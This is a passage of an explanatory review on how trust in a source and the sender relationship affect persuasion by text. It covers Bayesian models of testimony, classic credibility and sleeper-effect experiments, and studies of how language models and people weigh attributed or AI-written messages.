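# How Trust in the Source and Relationship with the Sender Affect Persuasion by Text

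## What trust in a source is, and how much it should move a reader

Persuasion by text is the attempt to change what a reader believes or does through writing. Advertisements, medical advice, a colleague's request and a fraudulent invoice all depend on it. Readers seldom check everything in a message, and much of its effect comes from who seems to have sent it. Social psychologists have studied this effect since the 1940s. Philosophers call it the problem of testimony, and ask when, and how far, one person may believe something because another has asserted it. The problem now also concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which read text from good and bad sources when they summarise documents, answer mail and carry out tasks for their users.

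### Basic terms

Persuasion is changing what a reader believes or how they evaluate something, and it can be honest. Deception is a sender's deliberate attempt to give the reader a belief that the sender thinks is false. That belief may not concern the subject of the message. For example, the sender of an email can state an invoice total correctly and deceive the reader only about who is asking for the money. Compliance is doing what a message asks, whether or not any belief has changed. An employee who finds a director's request odd but carries it out anyway has complied without changing her mind. Susceptibility is how much a message changes a reader's belief, answer or action compared with not receiving it. The comparison is needed because some people would have bought the product, and some models would have given the wrong answer, without the message.

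The source of a message is the person, institution or system to which the text or its reader attributes it, rightly or wrongly. Readers identify the source from source cues, such as a name, a job title, a label or a phrase like "according to the health ministry". They also use the relationship context, which is their relationship to the apparent sender (stranger, friend, superior, long-term correspondent), and channel cues, which are features of the route by which the message arrived.

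Source credibility is the degree to which a reader believes a source is competent and honest. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who ran the early experiments, called these two parts expertise and trustworthiness. A source can have one without the other. A surgeon paid by a manufacturer to promote an implant may know everything about it but have a reason to distort the truth, while a devoted friend may be honest but know nothing about implants. Neither is much help to a patient deciding whether the implant is safe.

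Readers rely on the source most when they cannot judge the content. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) draws on research finding that people rely on the source when a claim exceeds their competence, and that they turn their attention to who said it when a claim clashes with their own views. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of language models as readers, distinguishes source-level vigilance, about who is speaking, from content-level vigilance, about whether the message is coherent.

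A language model has to exercise both under unusual conditions. A person reading an email sees it in a mail program, may remember earlier messages from the same address, and can phone the sender. A model receives one continuous stretch of text, which usually begins with the application developer's instructions, followed by the user's words. The text also includes any documents the application retrieves from the web or a company's files, and the output of any programs the model has called, such as a calendar or an inbox. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But a sender's name reaches the model in the same form as the body of the message, so unless the application adds its own check, the model has no proof that a line attributed to the finance director came from that person. Training may help the model judge how far to believe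 a finance director, but it cannot establish that this one wrote the line.

### Measuring a reader's response

Studies of belief usually report attitude change in percentage points. Participants rate a claim on a scale, and the experimenters calculate the average difference between people who read the message and people who did not, or between each person's ratings before and after reading it. Studies of requests report a compliance rate, the share of recipients who took the requested action, such as clicking a link, filling in a form or making a payment. For language models, a common measure is the flip rate, the share of questions that a model first answers correctly and then answers wrongly after seeing a cue supporting the wrong answer.

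These figures cannot be converted into one another. Ten points of attitude change may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. A compliance rate of 10% shows how many people acted, but not what they believed. The flip rate leaves out of its denominator the questions the model got wrong at the start, and it counts only changes from one answer to another. With two possible answers, a model flips if its probability for the right one drops from 0.52 to 0.48, but not if it drops from 0.95 to 0.55. The stakes also differ, because a participant gives up nothing by moving a slider but loses money by making a payment. A compliance rate of 20% among office workers and a flip rate of 40% in a model therefore do not show that the model is twice as susceptible.

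Some studies of models measure how far probabilities move, which is closer to attitude change. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model configurations a new sentence bearing on a hypothesis, introduced either as something the model had "learned" or with the words "Someone said that". The models' probabilities moved between 16 and 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. Jhang does not claim to know whether that is a sensible discount for hearsay, because the test items specify which direction the probability should move but not how far. To judge a reader gullible or stubborn, we need some account of how far the message should have moved them.

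### A Bayesian model of testimony

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a report should move a reader. The reader starts with a prior probability that a claim, H, is true. On receiving a report of H, the reader multiplies the odds of H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The size of the update therefore depends on how the reader estimates those two probabilities.

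Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, derived them for scientific instruments that may or may not work, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the same model for testimony. The source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source asserts H when H is true and never when it is false. An unreliable source is a randomizer, which asserts H with probability a whatever the truth. Before the report arrives, whether the source is reliable has no bearing on whether H is true. It follows that

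P(report | H) = r + (1 − r)a

P(report | not-H) = (1 − r)a

The letter r stands for the reader's confidence that the source is reliable, which differs from the share of the source's statements that are true. When a is 0.5, a reader who sets r at 0.8 expects the source to be right 90% of the time, because an unreliable source, which answers at random, is still right half the time.

Take a claim that the reader thinks unlikely, with a prior of 0.2, and keep a at 0.5. A source with r = 0.8 would assert H with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The posterior, the reader's probability after the report, is

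(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

For a source with r = 0.3, the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and the posterior is about 0.32. This report raises the reader's belief by only 12 points, whereas the report from the more reliable source makes the unlikely claim probable. Expertise and trustworthiness both affect r. If the two are independent and a source needs both, r is roughly their product. Values of 0.9 for each give 0.81, while an equally expert source whom the reader gives a one-in-three chance of being honest has an r of 0.3. The paid surgeon's r is around 0.3.

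The source also limits how far the content can move a reader. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) analyses the two together, whereas older theories of argument mostly ignored the source. When a reader knows of some evidence only through a source, the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the source combine by multiplication into a single likelihood ratio. Increasingly strong evidence from a fully reliable source moves belief towards certainty, but with a partly reliable source belief levels off, because the reader must always allow for the source being wrong about the evidence. In the worked example, a source with r = 0.8 that reports a conclusive proof of H leaves the reader's belief in H at only 0.69, if the reader cannot check the proof and a randomizer would report such a proof half the time.

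Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's intuitions follow this pattern by giving 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues. In one, a speaker argued that a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects, and said that he had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better sources and more evidence both raised the ratings, and together they raised them more than their separate effects would predict. This extra effect was real but modest (an F statistic of 7.9, against 248 for the source and 102 for the evidence). Rating how convinced someone else should be is also not a direct measure of persuasion. A second experiment, in which 120 undergraduates rated their own belief in the merits of an energy drink, also supported the multiplicative account.

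### What a message does to trust in its source

The calculation runs in the other direction too. After the report, the probability that the source is reliable is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62

The first product in the denominator covers a reliable source reporting a truth, and the second covers an unreliable source asserting H at random. The reader's confidence in the source has fallen from 0.8 to 0.62, while confidence in the claim has risen from 0.2 to 0.69. It is consistent for the reader to believe this claim more and still be less inclined to believe the source's next one. If the prior for the claim had been 0.8, trust in the source would have risen to about 0.86.

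McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, uses a fair lottery to point out that a claim's improbability does not by itself lower trust in its source. Suppose a source reports that ticket 417 of a thousand has won. The prior is 0.001, and so is a, the probability that a randomizer picking a ticket would name 417. Trust in the source stays at 0.8, and the probability that 417 won rises from 0.001 to 0.80. In the model, trust falls when the prior is lower than a, meaning that a randomizer would be more likely than a reliable source to make the claim, as with a miracle cure.

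People appear to make both adjustments. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to judge claims attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some claims were expected, such as that having plenty to drink is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium is. Participants gave a claim more or less weight depending on its source, and they also changed their view of the source, without prompting, depending on how expected the claim was. A reader who is badly wrong about a subject will therefore find accurate claims unexpected and think less of the sources that make them.

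### Doubt about who sent the message

So far the reader has known who was speaking. A text offers only a source cue, which someone else may have put there. Suppose the apparent sender has r = 0.8, the message is genuine with probability q, and an impostor always asserts H to get the reader to accept it. The probability of the report is then 0.9q + (1 − q) if H is true and 0.1q + (1 − q) if H is false.

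With q at 0.9, the posterior drops from 0.69 to about 0.54. With q at 0.5, it drops to about 0.30, so a message in the name of a highly credible sender moves the reader slightly less than one that certainly comes from the doubtful source with r = 0.3. Naming a more credible sender soon stops helping. Even if the genuine sender were infallible and q were 0.9, the report would still appear one time in ten when H was false, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10 and the posterior could not exceed 0.71. Only better evidence of the sender's identity could raise that limit.

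The message itself is some evidence of who sent it. An impostor always asserts H, whereas the genuine sender would assert this unlikely claim only about a quarter of the time (0.26), so receiving it should lower q from 0.9 to about 0.70. A careful reader judges the sender's identity separately from the sender's competence and the argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) examined how language models justified their ratings of arguments attributed to sources that would not be expected to make them. The written justifications mixed doubts about the attribution with judgements of the argument, without stating any connection between the two.

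### Hearing it twice

How much a second report of H should move a reader depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose two sources, each with r = 0.3, report H independently, meaning that neither heard from the other and they did not rely on a common informant. The likelihood ratio of about 1.86 then applies twice, and the second report raises the posterior from 0.32 to about 0.46. If the second report is instead a copy of the first, then once the first existed, the copy would have appeared whether H was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 0.32. For the same reason, ten news sites that reprint one press release count as one source.

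Bovens and Hartmann also consider taking a second reading from the same instrument. If the instrument is a randomizer, it draws a new answer each time. Consistent answers therefore suggest that it is not a randomizer, which raises trust in both readings, though the reader loses the benefit of independence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second reading from an independent source is better when (1 − r)(1 − a) is less than one half, and one from the same source is better when it is greater. The table gives the posteriors for r = 0.3 and a prior of 0.2.

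| What the reader has received | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| One report and a copy of it | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Two fresh reports from one source | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Reports from two independent sources | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column describes a source that would rarely assert H if it were unreliable, so such a source would be unlikely to assert it twice by accident. It is hard for a person's second statement to count as "fresh", because someone who was mistaken on Monday will usually repeat the mistake on Tuesday. The second statement is then much more like a copy of the first.

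Agreement between independent witnesses can also restore credibility that one of them lost, as McGrew points out. For example, trust in the r = 0.8 source, which fell to 0.62 when it made an implausible claim, recovers to about 0.85 when a second, independent source of the same standing makes the same claim. But this depends on the sources being independent, which a reader can seldom verify from the text. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the Bovens and Hartmann analysis for comparing only extreme cases such as full independence, and most real sources do share some of their information. Two partly dependent reports at r = 0.3 should leave the reader somewhere between 0.32 and 0.46. Language models may still respond to repetition alone. In earlier work that Jhang reviews, their preference for institutional sources reversed once a text had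 repeated a claim from a low-credibility source several times.

### Where the model stops

The model's most obvious omission is motive. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* observes that readers of a human source can consider what the speaker stands to gain and what reputation the speaker has put at risk, and the model has no variable for either. Readers can account for some of this in the value they choose for a, but they have to reason about motives themselves. For a salesman who would praise the product regardless, a is near 1, and for someone whose interests run the other way, it is near 0. For the r = 0.3 source and the prior of 0.2, moving a from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the posterior from 0.27 to 0.57. This is the old idea that testimony against interest deserves extra belief. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* accepts that a concession earns credibility when the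 speaker loses something by making it, but adds that other facts about the case can cancel the gain.

Even so, a biased randomizer does not behave like a liar, who knows the truth and departs from it, and Claveau objects to treating unreliable sources as randomizers at all. The philosopher Erik Olsson and his co-author Staffan Angere built a rival model in which a source can be "anti-reliable", so that its word counts as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a worthless source leaves the reader's belief unchanged, while in Olsson and Angere's it may push belief the other way. Jhang's models sometimes did move the other way, and in several configurations the words "Someone said that" made such reversals more frequent, which a simple discount for hearsay would not produce.

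Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating a source's reliability. Outcome-based estimates depend on finding out later whether the source was right, while expectation-based estimates compare each report with what the reader already believes. Both models use expectation-based estimates. In simulations, artificial agents received ten reports from one source and revised their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after each. Agents that started with trust of about two thirds and no knowledge of how often such claims are true ended up scarcely more accurate than an agent that never revised its trust. None could detect a consistent liar, not even those built on the Olsson model, because an agent that begins by mildly trusting the source takes its consistency as confirmation. Telling the Olsson agents how often such claims are true helped only partly. These results suggest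 that readers who never find out whether a source was right have very little evidence from which to learn how far to trust it.

The model also describes only what a reader believes, while a message often asks the reader to act, and refusing has social consequences. Suppose an employee puts the chance that an urgent request really comes from her superior at 0.3, and thinks that ignoring a genuine request would be four times as bad for her as obeying a false one. By her own estimates, she does better to comply whenever the probability exceeds 0.2, so she complies even though she thinks the request is probably false. A high compliance rate is therefore compatible with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule.

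For these reasons the model serves as a standard of comparison, not a description of readers. Merdes and colleagues, who use such models themselves, conclude that current formal models still fall short of a compelling account of how people ought to treat testimony. The model does describe people better than one might expect. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, found that participants' numerical ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with a Bayesian model. Language models depart from the Bayesian model in several ways. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing, yet *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that it lowered language models' confidence and accuracy, and that conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six language models reliably spotted fabricated statistics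 in isolation but treated the same kind of statistics as valid when combining several sources into one answer.

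## How source credibility changes what people believe

Psychologists have mostly studied source credibility by giving different people the same text under different names. Hovland and Weiss set the pattern with the experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). History students at Yale read a booklet of four articles on topics then in the news, such as whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication. Some booklets attributed the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

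The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones, which gives 122 readings of each kind. Hovland and Weiss counted the readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position and subtracted those after which a student had moved away. The net shift was 23.0% of the readings for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

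The students learned about as much from the trusted articles as from the distrusted ones, answering 84% and 82% of the questions correctly. But they were more likely to think an article's conclusion was justified by the facts when it was attributed to a trusted source. Students who already agreed with the article thought so in 72% of cases when the source was trusted and 51% when it was not. Among students who did not already agree, the figures were 50% and 37%.

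The effect varied greatly by topic. For the submarine article, the net shift was 36% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s, while an article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. Each of these figures is based on only about 30 readings, so the result for any single topic is weak evidence on its own. Hovland and Weiss also acknowledge that, because no group read the articles without a named source, they could not tell whether the trusted names had increased the articles' effect or the distrusted names had reduced it.

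Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. The net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists debated that rise for the next fifty years.

### How large the effect is, and when it reverses

Researchers have argued much less about the immediate effect of source credibility. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that a highly credible source generally persuades better than a less credible one. The same holds for publishers' names. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a study of credibility and repetition, describes an experiment by Heinbach and colleagues in which participants read an invented article about superfoods, labelled as coming from the website of either the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German broadsheet,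 or the tabloid *Bild*. Participants' attitudes moved further towards the article's position when it carried the broadsheet's name.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 53 sets of data, with about 4,500 participants, from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message. Just after the message, people who had received it from a credible source were more persuaded than people who had received it from a non-credible one, by 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical method. This is a moderate effect. If attitudes are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the credible-source group will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. The sources in these experiments were chosen to differ widely in credibility,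 and Kumkale and colleagues left out studies whose participants had not noticed the intended difference, so a small difference between two real senders should matter less.

Sometimes the less credible source persuades more. Pornpitakpan found this in studies that varied credibility along with another factor, most often a feature of the message or its receiver. For example, Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a less credible source produced more favourable attitudes when people could use their own behaviour as a guide to what they thought. They explain this partly by self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own actions. Someone who signs a petition at an expert's request can attribute her decision to the expert's influence, but if the request came from a person of no standing, she may conclude that she signed because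 she believed in the cause. When people had no behaviour of their own to go on, high credibility did not make the source less persuasive.

A second kind of reversal depends on readers' own arguments. A reader who already favours a proposal may think up better arguments for it when a poor advocate defends it, and so become more convinced. She has less reason to do this when an expert makes the case. Hastak and Park (1989), in *Mediating Processes for Source Credibility Effects in Advertising*, argue that the favourable, neutral and unfavourable effects in this literature can be explained only if credibility works through several distinct processes.

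### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of those processes is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the merits of a message's claims. Readers do more of it when they have the motivation, for instance because the outcome affects them, and the ability, which includes knowledge of the subject, time and freedom from distraction. Undergraduates think harder about the arguments for a new examination policy if it will start next year than if it will start in ten years.

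At the low end of the scale, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route, and the reader relies on whatever is easy to judge. At the high end it takes the central route, and the reader weighs the arguments. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, resist later persuasion better and predict behaviour better. Most readers are somewhere in between. The model does not assign source credibility to either route. What the source does depends on how much the reader is thinking:

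- With little thought, the source is a shortcut. The reader applies a rule such as "experts are usually right" and adopts the conclusion. The strength of the arguments should then make little difference, and the new attitude should fade quickly.
- With a moderate amount of thought, the source affects whether the reader looks closely at all. An expert's name can be a reason to pay attention, which helps a strong case and exposes a weak one.
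- With a lot of thought, the source can be an argument in its own right. That a structural engineer thinks a bridge unsafe is evidence about the bridge.
- Careful readers can also be biased by the source. If they expect an expert to be right, they interpret ambiguous points in the expert's favour. This should show in their thoughts about the arguments as well as in their conclusions.
- Finally, the source can change how much confidence readers have in thoughts they have already had, which researchers call self-validation. Someone who was impressed by an argument and then learns that it came from an expert trusts her good impression more. Someone who found the argument poor may trust her bad impression more, and in that case the expert's name reduces persuasion.

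The model allows so many roles that it can explain almost any result after the fact. It can be disproved only where it specifies in advance which role should apply.

The shortcut role leads to the clearest prediction, that credibility should matter most to people who are least able or least motivated to think. Kumkale and colleagues tested this and found that it held for only some audiences. The table shows the difference in persuasion between credible and non-credible sources, in standard deviations, just after the message and at a follow-up about two weeks later on average.

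| Audience | Just after the message | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people with no existing attitude to the subject, such as those reading about an invented product, credibility mattered much more to the less knowledgeable. It also seemed to matter more when they received the message only once (0.78) than when the experimenters repeated it (0.53), though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance. Among people who already had an attitude, for example to capital punishment, knowledge made a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect of credibility on them was also about the same whether the issue affected them personally (0.33)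 or not (0.31).

On these figures, credible sources also persuade people with established views, but how much they do so no longer depends on ability and motivation in the way the model predicts. Both sides of an earlier dispute were therefore partly wrong. Hamilton, Hunter and Boster had argued in 1993 that peripheral processes operate only while people are forming an attitude, and Petty and his colleagues had replied that a prior attitude should make no difference. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people who already have an opinion rely on it and so need the source less. A Bayesian reader with a firm prior would also respond less to any report.

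Kumkale and colleagues sorted the experiments by topic rather than by what participants had thought beforehand, which weakens the comparison. Two coders judged whether people were likely to already have an attitude to each topic, and topics on which people have opinions differ from invented products in many other ways. The evidence on motivation is also limited. Only two data sets combined a personally relevant issue with an audience that had no prior attitude, and in both the follow-up was on the same day.

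The results fit the prediction about fading better. In the group with neither a prior attitude nor much knowledge, the effect of credibility fell by 0.39 between the two measurements, to 0.35. The effect of messages with no named source fell by only 0.07 over a similar interval, a change indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this pattern if readers in that first group had used the source as a shortcut. But 0.35 was still the largest follow-up figure in the table, so the effect was short-lived only relative to its initial size.

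There is some evidence for bias too. The Yale students' opinion of whether the same facts justified a conclusion changed with the name at the bottom. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, looked at people's thoughts more directly. They showed participants a videotaped message, played it again in twelve short segments, and asked them to write down what they had thought at each point the first time. Participants who believed that the message came from a credible source reported about twice as many thoughts agreeing with it. But thought reports do not distinguish bias well from other explanations. The result would be the same if participants had treated the source as evidence, or had accepted the conclusion first and found reasons for it when asked.

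The evidence on self-validation is more complicated. Later experiments found signs that a source without credibility strengthened readers' reliance on their own thoughts when a message used weak arguments against their existing views. This is the opposite of the simple version of self-validation, under which a credible source should always make people more confident in their own thoughts. The proposed reason for the finding is that readers want to defend views under attack, and a poor source makes it easier to feel sure of their objections.

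### Whether the source replaces the arguments

In the Yale results, students learned as much from articles they distrusted as from articles they trusted. They had read both, and the source's name still affected what they accepted. These results count against the strongest form of the idea that credibility works only as a shortcut, with people following either the source or the arguments.

A better test is to vary the source and the evidence together. If evidence displaced the source, credibility should stop mattering once a message contained some. In 1966 McCroskey published two experiments with messages about capital punishment and federal control of education, each in a version with evidence and a version without. Kumkale and colleagues list the effect of credibility in every condition:

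| Experiment and topic | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, federal control of education | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| 1, capital punishment | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2, federal control of education | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2, capital punishment | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The average effect drops from about 0.35 to 0.21 when the message contains evidence, but nearly all of that drop comes from the first row. In the other three rows, the average is 0.34 with or without evidence. Evidence did not generally make these readers stop caring about the source.

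Hahn and colleagues found that sixth-form students still took evidence into account when the source was good. The students gave extra evidence more weight when it came from a better source, as the Bayesian standard requires.

The case that source credibility replaces evaluation of the content is strongest for people who have no opinion, know little about the topic and see the message only once, but it is incomplete even for them. Messages without a named source kept their effect over time about equally well whether or not the audience had prior attitudes or much knowledge. This suggests that content could also persuade the people with the most reason to rely on the source. The literature lacks a good test of argument strength. Kumkale and colleagues wanted to include it in their analysis but could not, because experimenters had rarely varied it.

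A trusted name usually makes an argument more persuasive, especially when the reader has little else to judge it by. Paying attention to the arguments therefore gives readers little protection against a false attribution. Someone can read a forged expert report carefully and still give its conclusion more weight than if the report were unsigned.

### The sleeper effect

The rise in agreement with distrusted sources in the Yale experiment is an example of the sleeper effect, a delayed increase in the persuasiveness of a message that readers had reason to discount. Hovland and two colleagues first reported the effect in 1949. They measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after showing them an American army propaganda film, and on some questions the film appeared to have influenced them more after nine weeks.

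Their first explanation was that people forget who was speaking and remember what was said. The Yale data did not fit this well, because four weeks later more than half of the students could still name the distrusted source of an article they had initially disagreed with. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the link between source and content weakens. A student asked who wrote the submarine article may still be able to name *Pravda*, but the name no longer comes to mind when he is asked about submarines.

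If that is right, a reminder of the source should bring the difference back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Just after the message, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.02 among people who received no reminder and 0.75 among people whom the experimenters reminded of the source. This is good evidence that people had kept the information about the source but were not using it.

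The gap between trusted and distrusted sources can narrow over time even if distrusted messages don't gain influence. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) distinguish absolute from relative sleeper effects. In an absolute effect, agreement with the distrusted message rises by more than any change among people who never received it. In a relative effect, agreement with it only holds up better than agreement with a credible message. At Yale, the gap narrowed by 18 points, of which 10.7 came from the trusted sources' decline and only 7.4 from the distrusted sources' rise, or about nine readings out of 122.

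By the 1970s some reviewers doubted that the absolute sleeper effect existed. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, concluded that it appeared only under restrictive conditions, in subgroups defined by personality. Gillig and Greenwald then noted that no published study had found a statistically significant rise for a source of low credibility, although about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their own shelves treated the effect as established. All the significant results came from comparing a small or absent rise with a large fall.

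Gillig and Greenwald had wanted to use the sleeper effect in another study, but they failed to obtain it and kept trying, through seven replications with 656 participants in all. The messages argued against the wide use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups and for large doses of vitamin C. Agreement with messages from low-credibility sources was flat after 10 to 14 days, although the experiments were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Agreement with messages from credible sources did fall among people who had not been given counterarguments beforehand, and Gillig and Greenwald concluded that this fall could explain the earlier findings by itself.

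In their vitamin C experiment, the message first backfired, leaving people less favourable to vitamin C than a comparison group who had not seen it. Their agreement rose between the two measurements but stayed below the comparison group's level. Without that group, the rise would have looked like the delayed persuasion of a sleeper effect.

Thomas Cook and his colleagues replied that the failed studies had not met the conditions under which the effect should be expected. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the reason for discounting it must be strong enough to suppress that persuasion at first. Enough time must then pass for people to stop applying that reason, while they still remember the message and are somewhat influenced by it. These requirements are demanding, but when Charles Gruder and colleagues met them in 1978, they obtained the effect.

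Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran more than a dozen further experiments and found that the sleeper effect mostly appeared when people learned of the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it. Hovland and Weiss had used this order, putting the authors' names at the end. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed that the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing communications, and that the one received second fades faster. Kumkale and Albarracín, who pooled the available studies, also found larger rises in persuasion when the reason for doubt came last, when both it and the message had a strong initial impact, and when people were able or motivated to think about the message.

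The effect is therefore probably real, but it occurs only under particular conditions, and most distrusted messages will not become more persuasive with time. There is much stronger evidence that a credible source's advantage fades. For readers trying to avoid deception, it matters whether they doubt the sender before or after reading the message. A doubt that comes afterward may weaken the message's influence at first and then wear off, even if the reader can still recall the doubt when asked.

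An early warning does not remove the problem entirely either. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested warning labels on false news headlines and expected that showing the warning before the headline would prevent a sleeper effect. Belief in the headlines still rose over two weeks, though by less than when the warning appeared alongside the headline.

The same mechanism may also help a credible source who argues badly. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) argue that weak arguments can lead readers to discount an expert's message, so the expert fails to persuade them at first. If readers later forget how poor the arguments were but remember that an expert supported the conclusion, they may come to accept it. Earlier sleeper-effect studies could not have found this because none had examined argument strength.

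## How people respond when the source is an AI system

By 2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance. Language models can also write articles and campaign messages that are published under someone else's name. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 proposed similar rules. One argument for labels is that people will read a text more carefully if they know a model wrote it. The evidence so far suggests that knowing this affects readers' opinion of the source more than their beliefs or behavior.

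### How strongly AI-written text persuades

Researchers usually compare people's agreement with a statement before and after they read a model's argument or debate the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, put the typical effect at about 5 to 15 percentage points. They also cite experiments in which models influenced political opinions as effectively as political consultants and expert debaters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, an outcome that involves costly action as well as opinion.

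The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In their own experiments, Jones and colleagues saw a model move people's confidence in an answer by as much as 48 points. They had picked the questions each participant felt least sure about, and the model always argued against the participant's first answer, which left plenty of room for movement. In rounds where the model agreed as often as it disagreed, and nobody told participants the right answer, the average shift was 23 points. Models' persuasiveness also varied between domains such as health and politics in a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, cited by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) in *The persuasive power of large language models*.

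These figures combine the effect of the arguments with the effect of readers' opinions of AI. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its author.

### The same text under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one message supporting a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, to be told that a human policy expert wrote it, or to see no label. Participants rated their support for the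 policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference was statistically significant, although at least 89% of participants in each labelled group believed the label. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

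The experiment had no group that gave two ratings without reading a message, so some of the 9.74 points may come from asking people twice. That does not affect the comparison between labels, which is precise enough to exclude a large penalty for AI authorship. The standard error of the average shift implies that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The largest penalty inside the confidence interval is therefore a little under 0.2 standard deviations, about half the average advantage that Kumkale and colleagues found for credible over non-credible sources. The result is more striking because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately used issues on which few people have firm views, the conditions under which source credibility has mattered most in older research.

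However, the AI label described the model as an expert, so the comparison was between two kinds of expert. No label gave readers a reason to distrust the message, the way *Pravda*'s name did for the Yale students. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsements, and readers may have trusted the sources named in the text regardless of who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that this logical style may keep AI-written text from losing persuasiveness when it is labeled as AI, and that more personal, human-sounding appeals could lose some.

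Some results still hinted at a penalty for the AI label. Among participants who believed their label, those who saw the AI label moved 1.82 points less than those who saw the human one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Older participants responded significantly less well to the AI label than to the human one. Age was the only one of five background characteristics that made such a difference.

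Liu and colleagues tested a label that gave participants a reason to be suspicious. In April 2026, they introduced 403 adults from a nationally representative US sample to a new chatbot, described as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants debated the chatbot for three rounds about whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial position.

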